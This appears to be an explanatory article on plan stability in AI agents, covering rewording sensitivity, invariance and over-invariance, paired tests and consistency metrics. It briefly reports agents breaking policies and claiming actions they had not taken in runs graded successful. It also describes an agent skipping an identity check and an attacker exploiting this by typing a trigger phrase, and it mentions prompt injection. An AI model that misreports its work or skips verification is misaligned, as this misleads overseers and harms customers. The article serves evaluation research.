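# Plan stability in AI agents when irrelevant details of the input change

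## What is plan stability?

Plan stability is the degree to which an AI agent keeps to an equivalent plan when details of its input that are irrelevant to the task change. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools or acting in an environment. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text, and they take their tasks in ordinary language. People can word the same request in many ways, and developers can test an agent on only a few of them. If the agent's steps depend on the wording, passing a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave later than it appears to be.

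Suppose a customer writes "cancel my subscription" to a company's support agent and gives an account number. The agent asks for the email address on the account, checks that it matches, states what it is about to cancel, and cancels once the customer confirms. A second customer writes "end my plan" and also gives an account number, but the agent opens the account and cancels straight away. Both customers got what they asked for, but the agent never checked the second customer's identity, so anyone with the account number could have ended the service.

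*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of phrasings to illustrate a rewording that should make no difference. The skipped check is invented for this example, but the rule it breaks is an ordinary one. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a collection of customer-service tasks for testing agents, requires the agent to authenticate every customer at the start, by email or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. A sample refund test in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also includes an identity check among the tool calls the agent must make.

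### How an agent chooses its steps

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the environment (such as the current folder) and the user's message. The model reads this prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as numbers, and generates either a reply to the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting another tool, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

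The research literature has a compact notation for this. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out a now common design in which the model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. An observation is whatever comes back from the environment. A thought is text that the model writes along the way; it changes nothing outside, but it joins the context from which the model picks its next action. *ReAcTree* (2025) writes the choice of the action at step *t* as

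$$a_t \sim p_{LLM}(\cdot \mid P, g, c_t), \qquad c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where *P* is the initial prompt, *g* is the goal expressed in natural language, and *c* is the history of observations *o* and actions *a* up to that point. The tilde means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution.

In the formula, *g* stands for a string of words. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" express the same goal but are different values of *g*, so the model can give the same action a different probability for each. If an agent treats the two requests alike, it does so because training happened to produce that behavior.

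### How a small difference spreads

A changed word can affect later steps directly because it stays in the prompt. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one until the conversation grows so long that the program replaces it with a summary. The customer's original wording can therefore still be in the prompt when the model picks its tenth action, so two runs may match for several steps before they diverge.

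A changed word can also affect the plan through the environment, since each action determines what the agent reads next. Suppose the word "plan" makes the agent more likely to start with a tool named "get plan details" than with the account search. The tool returns a record with the customer's name, address and tariff. The context now resembles a conversation in which the identity check has already happened, so the agent becomes more likely to cancel next than to ask about an email address, even if the changed word directly affected only the choice of the first tool.

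Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced how two runs of a coding agent diverged. The task was to add a method to a class called Paginator in Django, a framework for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens. At token 94, the first run continued with a remark about searching for the class, and the second with a remark about checking the source code. In the first run, the agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while in the second it searched a whole directory. The searches returned different results and the agent made different edits, and only the second run's edit worked. Both runs had the same input and diverged because of non-determinism in the infrastructure that runs the model, so the example isn't evidence about the effect of wording. But the same mechanism applies when a user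 rewords a request. Once a single token differs, the model computes the probabilities of every later token from a different text, and a rewording introduces such a difference in the user's first message.

Two runs that diverge can also converge again. For example, an agent that reads the order history and then the account record has the same facts in its context after two steps as one that reads them in the opposite order. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) therefore distinguish a one-step detour that returns to the original path from a change that reshapes the rest of the run. Converging is harder after an agent has changed something outside its context, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, because no later step can return it to the same state as the other run.

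### Plans, trajectories and equivalence

A plan here is the set of steps an agent intends or takes to reach a goal, whether it writes them down in advance or chooses them one at a time. Codex has a built-in tool for recording and updating an explicit plan. The support agent in the example wrote nothing down, so its plan is the series of steps it took. An agent can also write one plan and carry out another, so a comparison has to specify whether it covers the written plan or the steps taken.

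A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations during one run. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

An irrelevant change is a change to the input that doesn't alter the goal, the constraints, or the facts that determine which plans are acceptable. Adding "please be quick" to a request doesn't change the goal, but it is a relevant change if company policy allows a shorter procedure for urgent cases, because it then affects which plans are acceptable.

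A plan is stable if it stays equivalent under such changes, but equivalence is hard to define. Two trajectories rarely match word for word, and they don't need to. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) counts two phrasings of a task as handled alike when both runs reach the required end state, whatever the agent did on the way. The two subscription runs are equivalent by that standard. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares the actions themselves. It treats two tool calls as equivalent when they do the same thing, for instance by calling the same tool with equivalent arguments, and as contradictory when the arguments lead to different outcomes, with a middle category for unclear cases. Comparing actions reveals the missing identity check, but a rigid comparison would also penalise an agent for doing two harmless lookups in the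 opposite order. A useful notion of equivalence therefore has to reflect what the job requires.

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as perfectly invariant to a given transformation if, for every problem in a set, its solutions to the original and transformed problems are equivalent in meaning. An agent may be stable when facts are reordered but not when a synonym replaces a noun, so a claim that an agent is "stable" is incomplete unless it specifies the change. Plan stability differs from this formal ideal because it is a matter of degree and covers the steps as well as the solution. The term also has an older meaning in classical planning. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, used it for keeping a new plan close to the old one after circumstances or goals change.

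### Four kinds of irrelevant change

Researchers classify irrelevant changes differently, but most of the changes they test fall into four categories. Each category has a point at which a change becomes relevant.

| Kind | Example | When it becomes relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan" | The company sells plans and subscriptions as separate products |
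| Reordering or reformatting | A database returns the same fields in a different order | The order is part of the request, as in "refund me, then cancel" |
| Renaming | A tool's "user ID" parameter becomes "customer reference" | The old name carried a warning that the new one lacks |
| Added distractors | The customer mentions writing from a train | The customer mentions writing from a relative's account |

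Instructions can be reworded in many ways. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, start from household instructions such as "put a book in sidetable". One variant swaps the nouns, so the agent has to put a novel in the end table. Another turns the command into a question, and a third replaces it with a hint that the side table is currently missing a book. Swapping the nouns is harmless only because the researchers make sure each phrase still refers to the intended object. The hint is more doubtful, since a listener could reasonably take it as a comment that calls for no action.

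Whether reformatting preserves the task can also depend on context. Gupta's list includes replacing a calendar date with "tomorrow", which preserves the task only if the agent knows today's date. It also includes mid-task corrections, where the user replaces one detail with another. These fit the definition badly because the agent works from a different instruction for part of the run.

Renaming, like rewording, replaces one label with another, but it changes the agent's environment rather than the user's instruction. Rabanser and colleagues separate these two kinds of change, and group renamed parameters with reordered fields and altered date formats as changes to the environment. The division follows who causes the change. Users vary their phrasing from one message to the next, whereas field names and formats change for every user at once when somebody updates the software. A distractor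 can appear in either place, as a stray sentence in the request or as a file or tool in the environment that the task does not need.

Zhang and Guo instead divide input changes into those that alter the words carrying the meaning (paraphrases and synonyms) and those that alter only the presentation (reordering, formatting and distractors). All five are supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged. Checking this is enough when a question has a single answer, but not when an agent has rules to follow, because a rewording can keep the answer and still change which steps are allowed.

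### Repeatability, success and resistance to attack

An agent may take different steps on two runs even when the input is identical. Rabanser and colleagues call steadiness under identical conditions consistency, and treat robustness to rewording as a separate dimension. An agent can have either without the other. An agent that always checks identity for "cancel my subscription" and never for "end my plan" is perfectly consistent but very unstable. If an agent instead makes the check nine times in ten under either phrasing, the wording has no effect, yet two runs, one with each phrasing, will differ on the check 18 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1, twice over). An experimenter has to measure this run-to-run variation and subtract it before attributing any difference to the wording.

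Task success is easier to measure than the plan, and most experiments report it. In *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) grade a run by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent's messages contain the required information. They acknowledge that a pass is necessary but may not be sufficient, because an agent could issue a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy demands and still leave the database in the right state. Stability does not imply success either, since an agent can fail in the same way every time, as Abichandani and colleagues point out. If rewording a task lowers the success rate by more than run-to-run variation explains, the agent must have done something differently. If the success rate holds steady, the plan may still have changed, for example by losing its identity check.

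Resistance to attack concerns inputs designed to do harm. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, hoping to divert it from its task. Plan stability concerns variation that arises without such intent, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their measurements. An agent that handles every ordinary phrasing alike might still follow a planted instruction. However, an attacker can also exploit an unstable plan without planting anything. Someone who discovers that the support agent skips its identity check when it reads the words "end my plan" can type them.

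## When should a plan stay the same, and when should it change?

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman describe a rule for human choices called invariance, which is that different descriptions of the same choice should produce the same preference. An agent breaks this rule if it checks a customer's identity when a request is phrased one way but skips the check when the same request is phrased another way. Tversky and Kahneman list invariance among the four main assumptions behind the standard theory of rational choice, and note that theorists who gave up some of the others still kept this one.

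### The case for invariance

People often change their choice when only the wording changes. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read survival figures. Of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and 34 were alive five years later. Of 100 who had radiation, all survived the treatment and 22 were alive five years later. Another group read the same figures as deaths. In the first group, 18 percent preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent in the second. The wording affected experienced physicians no less than clinic patients.

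Choosing by how options are described can also leave people worse off by their own standards. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) asked 150 people to make two choices together. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and most took a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, those two options give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The other two give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Yet 73 percent picked the worse pair. When other respondents were shown the combined options, all of them picked the better one.

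*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* turns the principle into a test for agents using a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way. Software testers developed such rules for programs whose correct output they couldn't look up, and the rules are useful for agents for the same reason. If an agent checks identity under one wording but not the other, one of the two runs is wrong unless the check is optional, even if the tester can't tell which.

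The invariance principle concerns preferences between options, so it doesn't require an agent with two equally good routes to take the same one every time. It also doesn't specify which descriptions are equivalent. Kahneman and Tversky's criterion is that people who recognize two versions as equivalent when they see them side by side should give the same answer when they see them apart. An agent acts for others, so the test is whether the user and whoever wrote the rules would accept different treatment of two requests if they saw them together.

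Kahneman and Tversky doubted that people could consistently make the same choice when only irrelevant details of a problem change. They suggested that one way to guarantee this is to translate every version of the problem into a single standard form before choosing. Software could do this more easily than a person, for instance by reducing each request to a customer, an order and an action. But the form leaves out any detail it has no field for, and that detail may matter.

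### Wording that carries information

In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer (2015) rejects invariance as a general norm because the choice of wording can carry information. In an experiment he cites, participants poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one, then were asked to place "the half-empty glass" at the edge of the table. Both glasses held the same amount, but most people moved the one that had started full. Similarly, a doctor who speaks of 90 percent survival rather than 10 percent mortality may be hinting that surgery improves the patient's chances. Speakers seem to choose such wordings for a reason. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) examines how people decide whether to report a pass rate or a fail rate, and one tendency it considers is naming whichever has increased.

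On this view, some of the classic evidence of irrationality shows people inferring what a description leaves out. In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. When one program was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When the same program was described as "400 people will die", only 22 percent did. Gigerenzer points out that neither description includes what happens to the remaining people, and cites experiments in which the effect vanished once researchers added that information. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this again with 1,697 American adults and found an effect even when both wordings gave full, matching information, so missing information can't explain all of it.

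Users also convey urgency or give hints through their choice of words, and an agent should take notice. So some rewordings that seem irrelevant do matter, but this is no reason for the plan to depend on rewordings that really are irrelevant.

The wording of a request can also be relevant to some steps of a plan but not others. Urgency is a reason to pick the fastest procedure the rules allow, and a hint in place of a direct request is a reason to ask whether the user wants anything done. Neither is evidence of who the user is, so the agent should still check the user's identity in both cases.

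### Equally good plans and useful variety

Many tasks have several acceptable plans, and an agent does nothing wrong by using one today and another tomorrow. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, build this into their definition of a task. They write *z* for a task together with its data and *z′* for a modified version, and count the two as the same task under this condition:

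$$\text{SameTask}(z, z') \iff P(z') = P(z) \;\land\; R(z') = R(z) \;\land\; Q(z') \equiv Q(z)$$

*P* stands for protected facts, such as the amount of a payment, *R* for protected relations, such as which payee an invoice names, and *Q* for the outcome that counts as finishing the job. The condition does not include a plan. A separate check tests whether at least one accepted plan still reaches the outcome.

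A single saved plan is a bad substitute for this definition. In a test without an agent, researchers changed each of 96 small cases and then replayed a stored solution. The solution failed in 32 cases where an approved backup route still completed the task, and it succeeded in 16 others even though the task had changed. An evaluator who insisted on the stored plan would have wrongly rejected the backup route in the first group and wrongly accepted the old plan in the second.

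Rabanser and colleagues value trajectory consistency (repeated runs taking similar steps) when people need to audit or reproduce a process, but they allow evaluators to leave it out of the score for open-ended creative tasks. Variation can be useful in those tasks, for example when a designer wants five different layouts.

The concession is narrow, though. It covers only the path, not the result, and they allow no worsening on their safety measures, which include compliance with rules. It also applies only to repeated runs on the same input. Sensitivity to wording is a poor source of variety, because the designer doesn't know which phrase will produce which layout. Asking for five different layouts works better, and all five should stay within the budget.

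### Four levels of sameness

These replies suggest requiring only some parts of an agent's behavior to stay the same. One could require this at four levels: the final state, respect for constraints, the order of consequential actions, and the whole plan. Suppose an employee asks an agent to "move last year's reports from the shared drive to the archive", and a colleague words the same job as "clear last year's reports off the shared drive and put them in the archive". Company rules forbid sending the files outside the company.

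Both requests should lead to the same final state, with the reports in the archive, gone from the shared drive, and every other file untouched. This is the least controversial requirement because it is what both employees asked for. But it doesn't restrict how the agent moves the reports, so the agent could meet it even by passing them through a public file-sharing site and deleting the upload afterwards.

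In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for hidden problems of this sort in customer-service runs that τ-bench had graded as successful. With GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as the agents, they found violations in 27 to 78 percent of these runs. The agents broke policies, misstated them, or claimed to have done things they had not. The study did not reword the tasks, though. GPT-5 judged the transcripts, and the violations also include lapses such as unanswered questions, so the figure isn't a count of skipped safety checks.

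**Respect for constraints.** The agent should keep the files inside the company under both wordings. Constraints often protect people outside the conversation, such as the clients named in the reports, and an employee can't waive their protection by choosing a different verb. The agent must respect the rule under every wording, not just act the same way each time, since an agent that always used the public site would also be consistent.

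**The order of consequential actions.** An action is consequential if it changes something outside the agent's own context. Cao and colleagues distinguish reads, writes and messages to the user, and in their scheme only writes alter the environment. But a message can matter just as much once somebody acts on it. In the clean-up, the safe order is to copy the reports, check the copies and then delete the originals. An agent that loads the reports into temporary memory, deletes the originals and then writes the archive gets the same result if all goes well, but loses the reports if the connection drops halfway. That risk doesn't depend on how the employee phrased the request, so the precaution shouldn't either. The order can vary where it makes no difference, such as whether March or February is archived first.

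**The whole plan.** At this level, the agent would have to list the folder with the same command, handle the files in the same order and write the same notes to itself. It is unclear who would benefit. Nobody loses anything if the agent sorts the files by date in one run and by name in another, and an agent held to a fixed plan could not switch to an approved backup route when the usual one is down. The best argument for this requirement is that uniform records are easier to audit, which benefits overseers rather than the user. Some jobs prescribe every step, as a laboratory protocol may, but those steps are then constraints, which the second level already covers.

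### Over-invariance

An agent can pass a test of sameness at any of these levels by ignoring the instruction. For example, a clean-up agent that always moves last year's reports to the archive will handle every rewording of that request identically. But if an employee asks it to copy the reports instead, it will still move them, deleting the originals. This failure to change the plan when something relevant has changed is called over-invariance.

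The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Researchers already knew that a classifier could make errors by being too sensitive, changing its answer after an alteration that leaves the object the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that classifiers also make errors by being too invariant. Working with handwritten digits and photographs, they could alter the content that determines the correct label in almost any image without changing the network's internal activity.

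Training a model to ignore irrelevant changes can make it more likely to miss relevant ones. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) examined classifiers trained to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of the original. Some images within that distance show something different from the original, and these classifiers were more likely to miss the difference than classifiers without this training.

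Robot policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, may seem robust to rewording because they make little use of the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting the instructions lowered the success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, from 97.1 to 81.5 percent, whereas changing the robot's starting position lowered it to 37.2 percent. On one group of tasks, removing the instruction altogether hardly changed success. When the researchers replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the robots still tended to go for the original object.

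A model can often infer the task from the camera image alone. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model that never received the instruction succeeded on 44.6 percent of runs across 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for a model that did. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image was nearly enough. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot that followed almost the same path when its instruction was replaced with a string of meaningless letters.

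Robot policies do not always ignore language. Fei and colleagues found a large drop in performance on longer tasks when they removed the instruction. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions for recorded scenes and measured how the movements predicted by two newer models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, changed. The predictions changed little when the instruction was rephrased or named an object that wasn't there. They changed strongly when the instruction was empty, and especially when directions were reversed, such as "left" for "right". Yet in *LangGap* (2026), which keeps the tabletop fixed and changes the task, π0.5 has a success rate of 29.3 percent when the object changes and zero when the target location changes. Testing π0.5 with only an empty instruction would have missed these failures.

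Language-model agents have a similar weakness. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took states from the middle of recorded runs, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and told the model that it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3 percent of responses in a simulated household, 94.6 percent in a simulated shop and 36.7 percent in a simulated science laboratory. In the household, it acted in 99.7 percent of responses when the history suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object after carrying it to a shelf, and in 28.9 percent when a choice was still open. These figures cover single next actions, not whole plans or task success. The test is also crude, because finishing a half-done job is sometimes a reasonable guess.

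### Paired tests

Every test of invariance therefore needs a second test in which a relevant detail changes. For the clean-up agent, the first test rewords the whole request, and the agent should behave equivalently. The second changes "move" to "copy", and the agent should leave the originals in place.

A change that matters may be much smaller than one that doesn't, so a tester can't sort changes by size. Shahriyar and colleagues tried this with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. They set the cutoff to accept 95 percent of harmless edits. Across four embedding models, it also accepted 75 to 100 percent of edits that changed the task, such as swapping the payee on an invoice. It rejected 24 to 45 percent of edits that inserted a hostile note but left the task unchanged, because adding a note changes the embedding more than replacing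 one name does. Their own check avoids this error by comparing the payee and amount directly, but someone must first list the facts that matter. For a freely worded request, a person may still have to judge whether a change matters.

The tester also has to specify how the plan should change, because an erratic agent will change its plan after any edit. Liu and colleagues do this in a second experiment. They keep the history and the current observation but substitute a different task, after checking that the new task is achievable and that the originally recorded action is wrong for it. If a shopper now wants a red item and the agent still selects blue, that is an error. Such errors mostly became more frequent as the researchers fine-tuned models on recorded runs.

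The two results then need a joint score. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, removed a necessary detail from each of a set of command-line tasks and put it in a place where the agent would come across it, such as a file. Beside this cue they put an unrelated instruction as a distractor. Their score is a product:

$$T = U \times R$$

*U* is the rate at which the agent completes the task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it can solve when the instructions are complete. *R* is the rate at which it leaves the distractor alone after seeing it, which avoids one unneeded step in the plan. An agent that ignores everything it finds gets a perfect *R* but can't use the cue, so its score is close to zero.

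GPT-5.5 had the highest *U* (the result on cues) of ten models, at 85 percent, but its *R* (the result on distractors) was only 27 percent, for a score of 23 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72 percent, with a *U* of 77 percent and an *R* of 94 percent. Mavali and colleagues also tried six defenses against prompt injection, which could stop agents from following distractors but often stopped them from using the cues as well. If the test had included only distractors, these defenses would have looked like an improvement.

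## How is plan consistency measured?

A paired test needs a rule for deciding whether the agent behaved alike in both runs. Researchers have proposed many rules, which differ mainly in how much of a run they compare. The coarsest compare only success or failure, and the finest compare individual tool calls.

### Success and failure

The simplest approach is to repeat a task and see whether the result is the same each time. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times on the same input. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of successful runs on task *t*, their outcome consistency over *T* tasks is

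$$C_{out} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from ability.

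With only five runs, the score overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but averages 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and sometimes split four to one or five to none. Rabanser and colleagues corrected a mistake in this calculation after an earlier preprint, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

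A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs. It comes from τ-bench, and Gupta applies it to reworded tasks as well as repeated ones. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k equals $p^k$. Under these conditions, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time succeeds in all of eight runs only 43 percent of the time.

Suppose two agents both succeed on 60 percent of runs. One always solves the same six tasks out of ten, while the other has a 60 percent chance on every task. The average chance of solving a task on all five of five runs (pass^k with k = 5) is 0.60 for the first agent and 0.08 for the second. Unlike outcome consistency, pass^k doesn't increase when an agent fails the same tasks every time. Neither measure uses information about the steps the agent took.

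To measure the effect of wording, Rabanser and colleagues compare accuracy on the original instructions, $Acc_0$, with accuracy on paraphrases, $Acc_{para}$:

$$R_{prompt} = \min\left(\frac{Acc_{para}}{Acc_0},\, 1\right)$$

This ratio compares totals, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 8 of ten under one wording and tasks 3 to 10 under another. Its accuracy is 80 percent both times, so $R_{prompt}$ is 1, the best possible score. Yet four outcomes changed, because the agent solved tasks 1 and 2 only under the first wording and tasks 9 and 10 only under the second. A user whose request resembles task 1 would find the agent very sensitive to wording.

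The cap at 1 also biases the measure downward. Accuracy varies by chance from one batch of runs to the next, and the cap removes the upward variation but keeps the downward variation. Even an agent unaffected by wording will therefore average slightly below 1.

### Answers and final states

Comparing runs task by task prevents this cancellation. Zhang and Guo record the agent's final answer to each original question and check whether its answer to a modified version differs. For *N* questions, the inconsistency rate is

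$$IR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[a_i^{variant} \neq a_i^{orig}\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. In the ten-task example, the rate would be 0.4 if each task had a single correct answer. The reference is the agent's own earlier answer, so a tester can calculate the rate without knowing which answer is correct.

However, each question has only one reference run. If the agent would have given a different answer on a second run of the original question, the inconsistency rate counts that difference as an effect of the modification. Judgments about whether two open-ended answers match are also uncertain. When a second language model re-judged 1,486 decisions, it agreed only moderately with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

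An agent's final message is often a poor guide to what it did. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran agents repeatedly on identical requests and found that fewer than 5 percent of their final messages matched exactly, even when the agents called the same tools in the same order. Comparing meaning instead of exact text only partly solves this problem. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* scores each solution by its similarity to a reference solution and treats the agent as stable if rewording the problem changes this score by less than 0.05. Two different wrong solutions could be equally similar to the reference and so pass as stable. A separate comparison of the two reasoning traces may catch some of these cases.

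Gupta's solution is to compare what the runs leave behind. The *action metamorphic relations* in ReliabilityBench have two parts: a change to the task description, and a statement of how the final state should change as a result. For an irrelevant change, the final state should still meet the same goal. If $S_0$ is the starting state, $S_f$ and $S'_f$ are the final states under the two descriptions, and *v* is a program that returns 1 when the goal has been met, the test is

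$$v(S_f, S_0) = v(S'_f, S_0)$$

In the travel tasks, for example, the program looks up the reservation and checks that its status is "confirmed" and the passenger is correct. The same format works for relevant changes. If the customer wants two seats instead of one, the relation would be that the second final state contains one more seat than the first.

This equation compares only the verdicts, so it can hold even when the final states differ. If the agent books the wrong flight under one wording and no flight under the other, both runs fail and the equation holds. The verdict also depends on what the program checks, so a program that checked only the status and the passenger would miss a second, unwanted booking. Comparing the two final databases directly would catch both problems, but the tester would first have to remove details that differ between any two runs, such as timestamps.

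Even a complete comparison of final states would miss a skipped identity check, because looking at a record leaves no mark on the database.

### Actions and their order

To detect a missing check, a tester has to compare the actions. Rabanser and colleagues do this in two ways, one that ignores order and one that includes it. If a plan has the steps look up, verify, cancel and confirm, either comparison can show that the verify step is missing, but only the second can show that it was moved after cancel.

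The measure that ignores order calculates what share of the agent's actions falls into each type. If *P* and *Q* are these shares for two runs and *M* is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

Rabanser and colleagues compare the share of each type of action across runs. The difference between two runs is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. They average this difference over all pairs of runs and subtract the result from 1, so higher scores mean greater consistency.

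If the agent swaps "verify" and "cancel", each action type still makes up a quarter of the plan, so the divergence is 0, even though the agent now cancels the subscription before finding out who is asking. Repeating the entire four-step plan would also give a divergence of 0, because the shares stay the same.

Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, and dividing it by the length of the longer sequence puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. In a four-step plan, swapping "verify" and "cancel" takes two substitutions, for a distance of 0.5, while dropping "verify" takes one deletion, for a distance of 0.25. By this measure, a plan that never checks identity is closer to the correct plan than one that checks it too late.

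Researchers in classical planning faced the same choice about order. Their programs build plans from formally defined actions, so it is easy to tell whether two actions are the same. Fox and colleagues wanted to know how far a replacement plan departs from the original. They took the word "stability" from control theory, as *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains. Their distance counts the actions that appear in one plan but not in the other:

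$$D(\pi_0, \pi_1) = |\pi_0 \setminus \pi_1| + |\pi_1 \setminus \pi_0|$$

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, objected that this distance ignores the order of actions and their results. A plan with A before B is at distance zero from one with B before A. Their alternative finds the longest series of actions that both plans contain in the same order, then divides the total number of leftover actions by the combined length of the two plans.

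They also compare the expected final states by listing every fact that could be true or false and calculating the share on which the states differ. Plan proximity combines this share, $\hat{D}_s$, with the ordered difference between the plans, $\hat{D}_p$:

$$PP = 1 - \alpha\hat{D}_p - (1-\alpha)\hat{D}_s$$

The weight α is 0.5 by default. In a large database, a serious error may change only one fact in thousands and barely affect the score.

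The table applies four of these distances to the subscription plan. In the last row, the plan has an extra, harmless step in which the agent reads the customer's tariff after the look-up. Higher numbers mean a greater difference from the original plan.

| Change to the plan | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Edit distance | Actions in only one plan | Ordered difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "verify" and "cancel" | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
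| Drop "verify" | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Add "read tariff" | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.11 |

None of the four measures clearly separates the missing identity check from the harmless extra look-up. If dropping the check leaves the final state unchanged, plan proximity is 0.93, which Patrón and Birch would read as 93 percent similarity. The problem gets worse in longer plans, where dropping one check from 40 steps gives an edit distance of only 0.025.

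These distances don't measure how dangerous a change in plan is, because they give every action the same weight. A tester could give consequential actions more weight, but it's simpler to check the rule directly by testing whether "verify" comes before "cancel". Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance in a similar way, using a language model to check the full record of each run for violations of listed constraints, including identity verification in the customer-service tasks. Comparing compliance across wordings would show whether the agent still verifies identity when the input is reworded. It wouldn't reveal the loss of an unlisted precaution, and the judging model can make mistakes.

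### Arguments and detours

Two runs can call the same tools in the same order and still do different things. An agent might cancel account 4471 in one run and account 4417 in the other. Yagubyan therefore scores tool names and arguments separately. Tool Sequence Similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance between the lists of tool names, averaged over all pairs of runs. Argument Consistency lines up two runs by step number and compares the arguments at each step. If $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are the sets of argument names and values at step *i*, the score for that step is

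$$\frac{|f_i \cap f'_i|}{|f_i \cup f'_i|}$$

Suppose a cancellation call takes an account number, a date and an instruction on whether to email the customer. If two calls differ only in the email instruction, they share two of four distinct items and score 0.5. If they differ only in the account number, they also score 0.5, even though one of them cancels the wrong customer's subscription. Differences in arguments did not predict failure in Yagubyan's tests, but an average of these scores can hide a rare and serious error.

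Matching runs by step number also causes problems. If one run starts with an extra look-up, every later call in that run is compared with the wrong call in the other. Yagubyan acknowledges that the score therefore mixes differences in arguments with differences in structure, and assumes that calls to different tools share no arguments and so score 0. But "verify" and "cancel" might both take only the account number, and the formula as written would then give a perfect score to a step where one run checked the customer's identity and the other cancelled the subscription.

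Zhang and Guo measure how long a difference lasts, using a metric called cascade depth. Starting at the first step where the modified run differs from the original, it counts the consecutive steps before the modified run produces a step that matches a later one in the original.

The result depends on what counts as a match. Zhang and Guo's strict version requires identical text apart from spacing, which language models seldom produce when they write out their reasoning. Three other versions, which differ in strictness, accept steps that share enough words. On one set of arithmetic problems, paraphrases and synonyms caused deeper cascades than changes in presentation when the standard was loose, but at the strictest of these three levels the difference could have been due to chance. Cascade depth also covers only runs whose final answer changed, so it excludes a run that skips a safety check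 but still reaches the same answer.

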